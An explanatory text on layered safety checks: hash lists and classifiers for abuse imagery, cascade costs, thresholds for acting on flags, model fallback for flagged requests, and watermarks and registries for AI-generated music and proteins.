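When a system combines a hash list with a classifier, the most important measure of the classifier is its miss rate on unlisted images. Its accuracy on listed images adds almost nothing, because the list would catch those anyway. Developers also train the classifier on verified material, which may resemble the listed images more closely than it resembles the newest images.

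Two classifiers from different companies may be less independent than they appear. Thorn trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline, and OpenAI developed its new one with NCMEC's help, so both could be weak on kinds of images that seldom reach NCMEC. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers for unlisted CSAM. Blind spots can therefore extend across the industry, because an image that one platform's classifier misses will probably get past the same classifier elsewhere.

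Checks are more likely to make different mistakes when they use different evidence. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes customer checks as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse of synthetic DNA. If an ordered protein resembles nothing on a list, a customer check can still reveal that the customer's laboratory doesn't exist. A second program that compared the order with the same list would add much less protection.

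### Why cheap checks usually run first

Running a cheap check first can save money, but the saving depends on what happens to the items it does not flag. Let c be the cost of the cheap check, d the cost of the expensive one, and s the share of items that go on to the second. The average cost per item is:

cost = c + s × d

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 100. If the first check sends 10% of items to the second, about the share in Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the average is 11 units per item instead of 100. But the second stage never checks an item the first one wrongly cleared, so developers have to make the first stage very sensitive and accept many false alarms from it.

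OpenAI uses its policy-reading models in a similar way, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Fast classifiers sort the content, and the slower reasoning models examine only part of it.

A hash check saves much less on ordinary uploads, because few pictures match and nearly all of them still need the classifier. If one picture in 1,000 matches, checking hashes first uses an average of 1 + 0.999 × 100, or 100.9 units per picture, slightly more than running the classifier alone. The better reason to use a hash check is that a company can act on a close match with more confidence than on a classifier's score.

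Timing also affects the order. Artificial Analysis notes that a check on the user's request can run alongside the main model, so the user may not notice any delay. A check on the answer may have to hold back text that the model has already written.

### What happens after a flag

A flag can lead to a refusal, a review, a warning, a report to the authorities or an answer from a weaker model. Some of these responses do much more harm than others when the flag is wrong, so a system should require more certainty before using them.

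The refusal rule from the copyright section also applies to these responses. A response is worthwhile when the chance p that the flag is correct exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the harm the response prevents if the flag is correct and C is the harm it does to an innocent user if the flag is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100. If handing the question to a weaker model does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user, it is worthwhile when p is above about 1%. If closing the account and reporting the user does 900 units of harm to an innocent person, p must exceed 90%. A single classifier can support both responses with two thresholds, or with a low threshold followed by human review.

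Newsroom America reports that in early tests of OpenAI's new image classifier, reviewers at fal, one of the companies testing it, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. That rate is high for such rare material, and some of the other 28% may have broken the rules in other ways, but it is far too low to justify reporting people without review.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before OpenAI will let them use its classifier. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes safety software, offers a free tool, Coop, for doing both. Coop combines perceptual hash matching with the Google and OpenAI classifiers, so a small company with staff to review flagged content can build much the same layers as a large one.

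Reviewers also need to see more than the flagged item. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says trained staff consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. This context may clear someone whose message looked suspicious by itself, but reviewing it exposes more of that person's private conversation.

OpenAI has added a milder response for users who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. The system interrupts them with a warning and directs them to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though the user can still reach specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Repeated flags usually make an innocent explanation less likely, but a social worker who asks similar questions every week could trigger the same false alarm each time, so OpenAI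 should not count those flags as independent evidence.

### Handing a request to a weaker model

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When the classifiers flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was told about the change.

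Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that handing flagged requests to a weaker model limits the harm because that model lacks the skill for the most dangerous tasks. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with this safeguard performed about as well as Opus 4.8. But the safeguard gives no protection when the classifiers miss a request, because the stronger model then answers it.

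The hand-over happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That would be a very high rate for outright refusals, even though each session includes many requests. Anthropic accepted it because most innocent users still got a useful answer. By September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

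Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a user can trigger a hand-over without typing anything suspicious. The weaker model then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. It has its own safeguards and may refuse the request too. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead.

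Developers who use Fable 5 in their own products have to set this up themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every request must include the setting. If a developer forgets it in one part of a program, users of that part get a refusal.

Anthropic at first made one of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users, but soon replaced it with a visible hand-over. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one could be more narrowly targeted and cause very few false positives. But the company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users wrongly flagged by an invisible safeguard get a worse answer without knowing they were flagged, so the company would hear about fewer of its mistakes.

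Anthropic also considers certainty when deciding which blocked requests to charge for. In June, it did not charge customers for the text they sent if a classifier blocked it before the model began to answer. By September, it was charging for such blocks in biology and two other categories, to discourage coordinated attacks. It chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates but did not publish those rates. A biologist whose work triggers a false alarm still has to pay.

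### Listing what a generator has made

Most registries in this field list forbidden items. A company that runs an AI generator can instead list everything the generator produces. A match then shows where a file came from, and the service that finds the file can decide whether to label it, remove it or leave it alone.

Audible Magic fingerprints each track when the music generator Udio creates it, and adds the fingerprint to a database. If somebody later uploads the track to a streaming service that uses the database, the service can identify it as Udio's. Without the fingerprint, an ordinary listener might be unable to tell where the track came from, and a classifier would have to estimate its origin from the sound.

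This kind of list avoids the main weakness of CSAM lists, which is that someone has to find and verify an item before it can be listed. A new track has an entry before anyone can share it. But every song adds an entry, so a generator that makes 7 million songs a day, GEMA's estimate for Suno, would add about 2.5 billion a year. A longer list needs stricter matching, as with image hashes.

### Marking AI-designed proteins

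A watermark can identify a generator's output without a list. The generator puts a hidden pattern into whatever it makes, and anyone with the right key can test for the pattern.

A simple protein watermark could use the many positions in a protein where more than one amino acid would work. The key divides the choices at each position into two equal groups, and the generator favours one of them. An unmarked protein with 100 such positions would have about 50 amino acids from the favoured group, with a standard deviation of 5. A marked protein might have 70, which is four standard deviations above the average and very unlikely to happen by chance. Short pieces are harder to recognise because, with only 25 positions, the same 70% would be just two standard deviations above the average.

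Google DeepMind announced SynthID Bio, a family of watermarks for biology, on 30 September 2026. Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *SynthID Bio*, present it as a way to strengthen biosecurity and scientific integrity. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, an algorithm creates the mark by changing specific amino acids in a protein's sequence. When a customer orders DNA for the protein, the supplier could use a key to confirm that the mark is present and matches what the customer has said about the design.

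The mark would be most useful for unfamiliar sequences. A supplier can no longer assume that a sequence unlike anything in its database comes from an undiscovered natural organism, because an AI tool may have designed it. Checking such sequences by hand can delay legitimate research. A mark from a design tool with good safeguards would give the supplier some reason to trust the order, though it would not prove that the protein is harmless. The supplier would still compare the order with sequences of concern, as usual.

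A watermark is useless to scientists if it stops their proteins from working, so DeepMind tested watermarked proteins in a laboratory (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*). The proteins were binders, which attach to a particular target. On all three targets tested, marked designs were as likely to bind as unmarked ones, and bound as strongly. This is good evidence that binders still work when watermarked, but other kinds of protein may tolerate fewer changes. In its announcement, DeepMind called detection of the watermark near-perfect but gave no rate.

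Because the mark is in the sequence itself, a supplier with the key can check it without sending the customer's design to a central database. *Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design*, an earlier proposal for a similar system, lists this privacy as an advantage. The key needs protection, however, because a false mark could make a dangerous order look trustworthy. DeepMind acknowledges that resistance to deliberate tampering remains a challenge, and experts quoted in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* said that AI tools could also remove the marks. Removal is less worrying if suppliers use the mark only as a reason to trust an order, because unmarked orders still go through the ordinary checks.

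### Generators that do not cooperate

Udio's registry and SynthID Bio cover only generators whose developers choose to take part. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, which introduced a related watermark for text, notes that the companies running the generators have to coordinate. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that many protein design tools are open source, and that later changes to a protein may alter its mark.

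DeepMind has partly addressed this for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, by building the watermark into the model's weights. Anyone who runs that version gets marked predictions, but this does not affect people who use another model.

A missing mark or registry entry is weak evidence that a person made something. Suppose a streaming service receives 100,000 tracks, 30,000 of them made by AI, and 60% of those AI tracks come from generators that register their output. A perfect registry would identify 18,000 tracks. Of the remaining 82,000, 12,000, or about 15%, would still be AI-generated.
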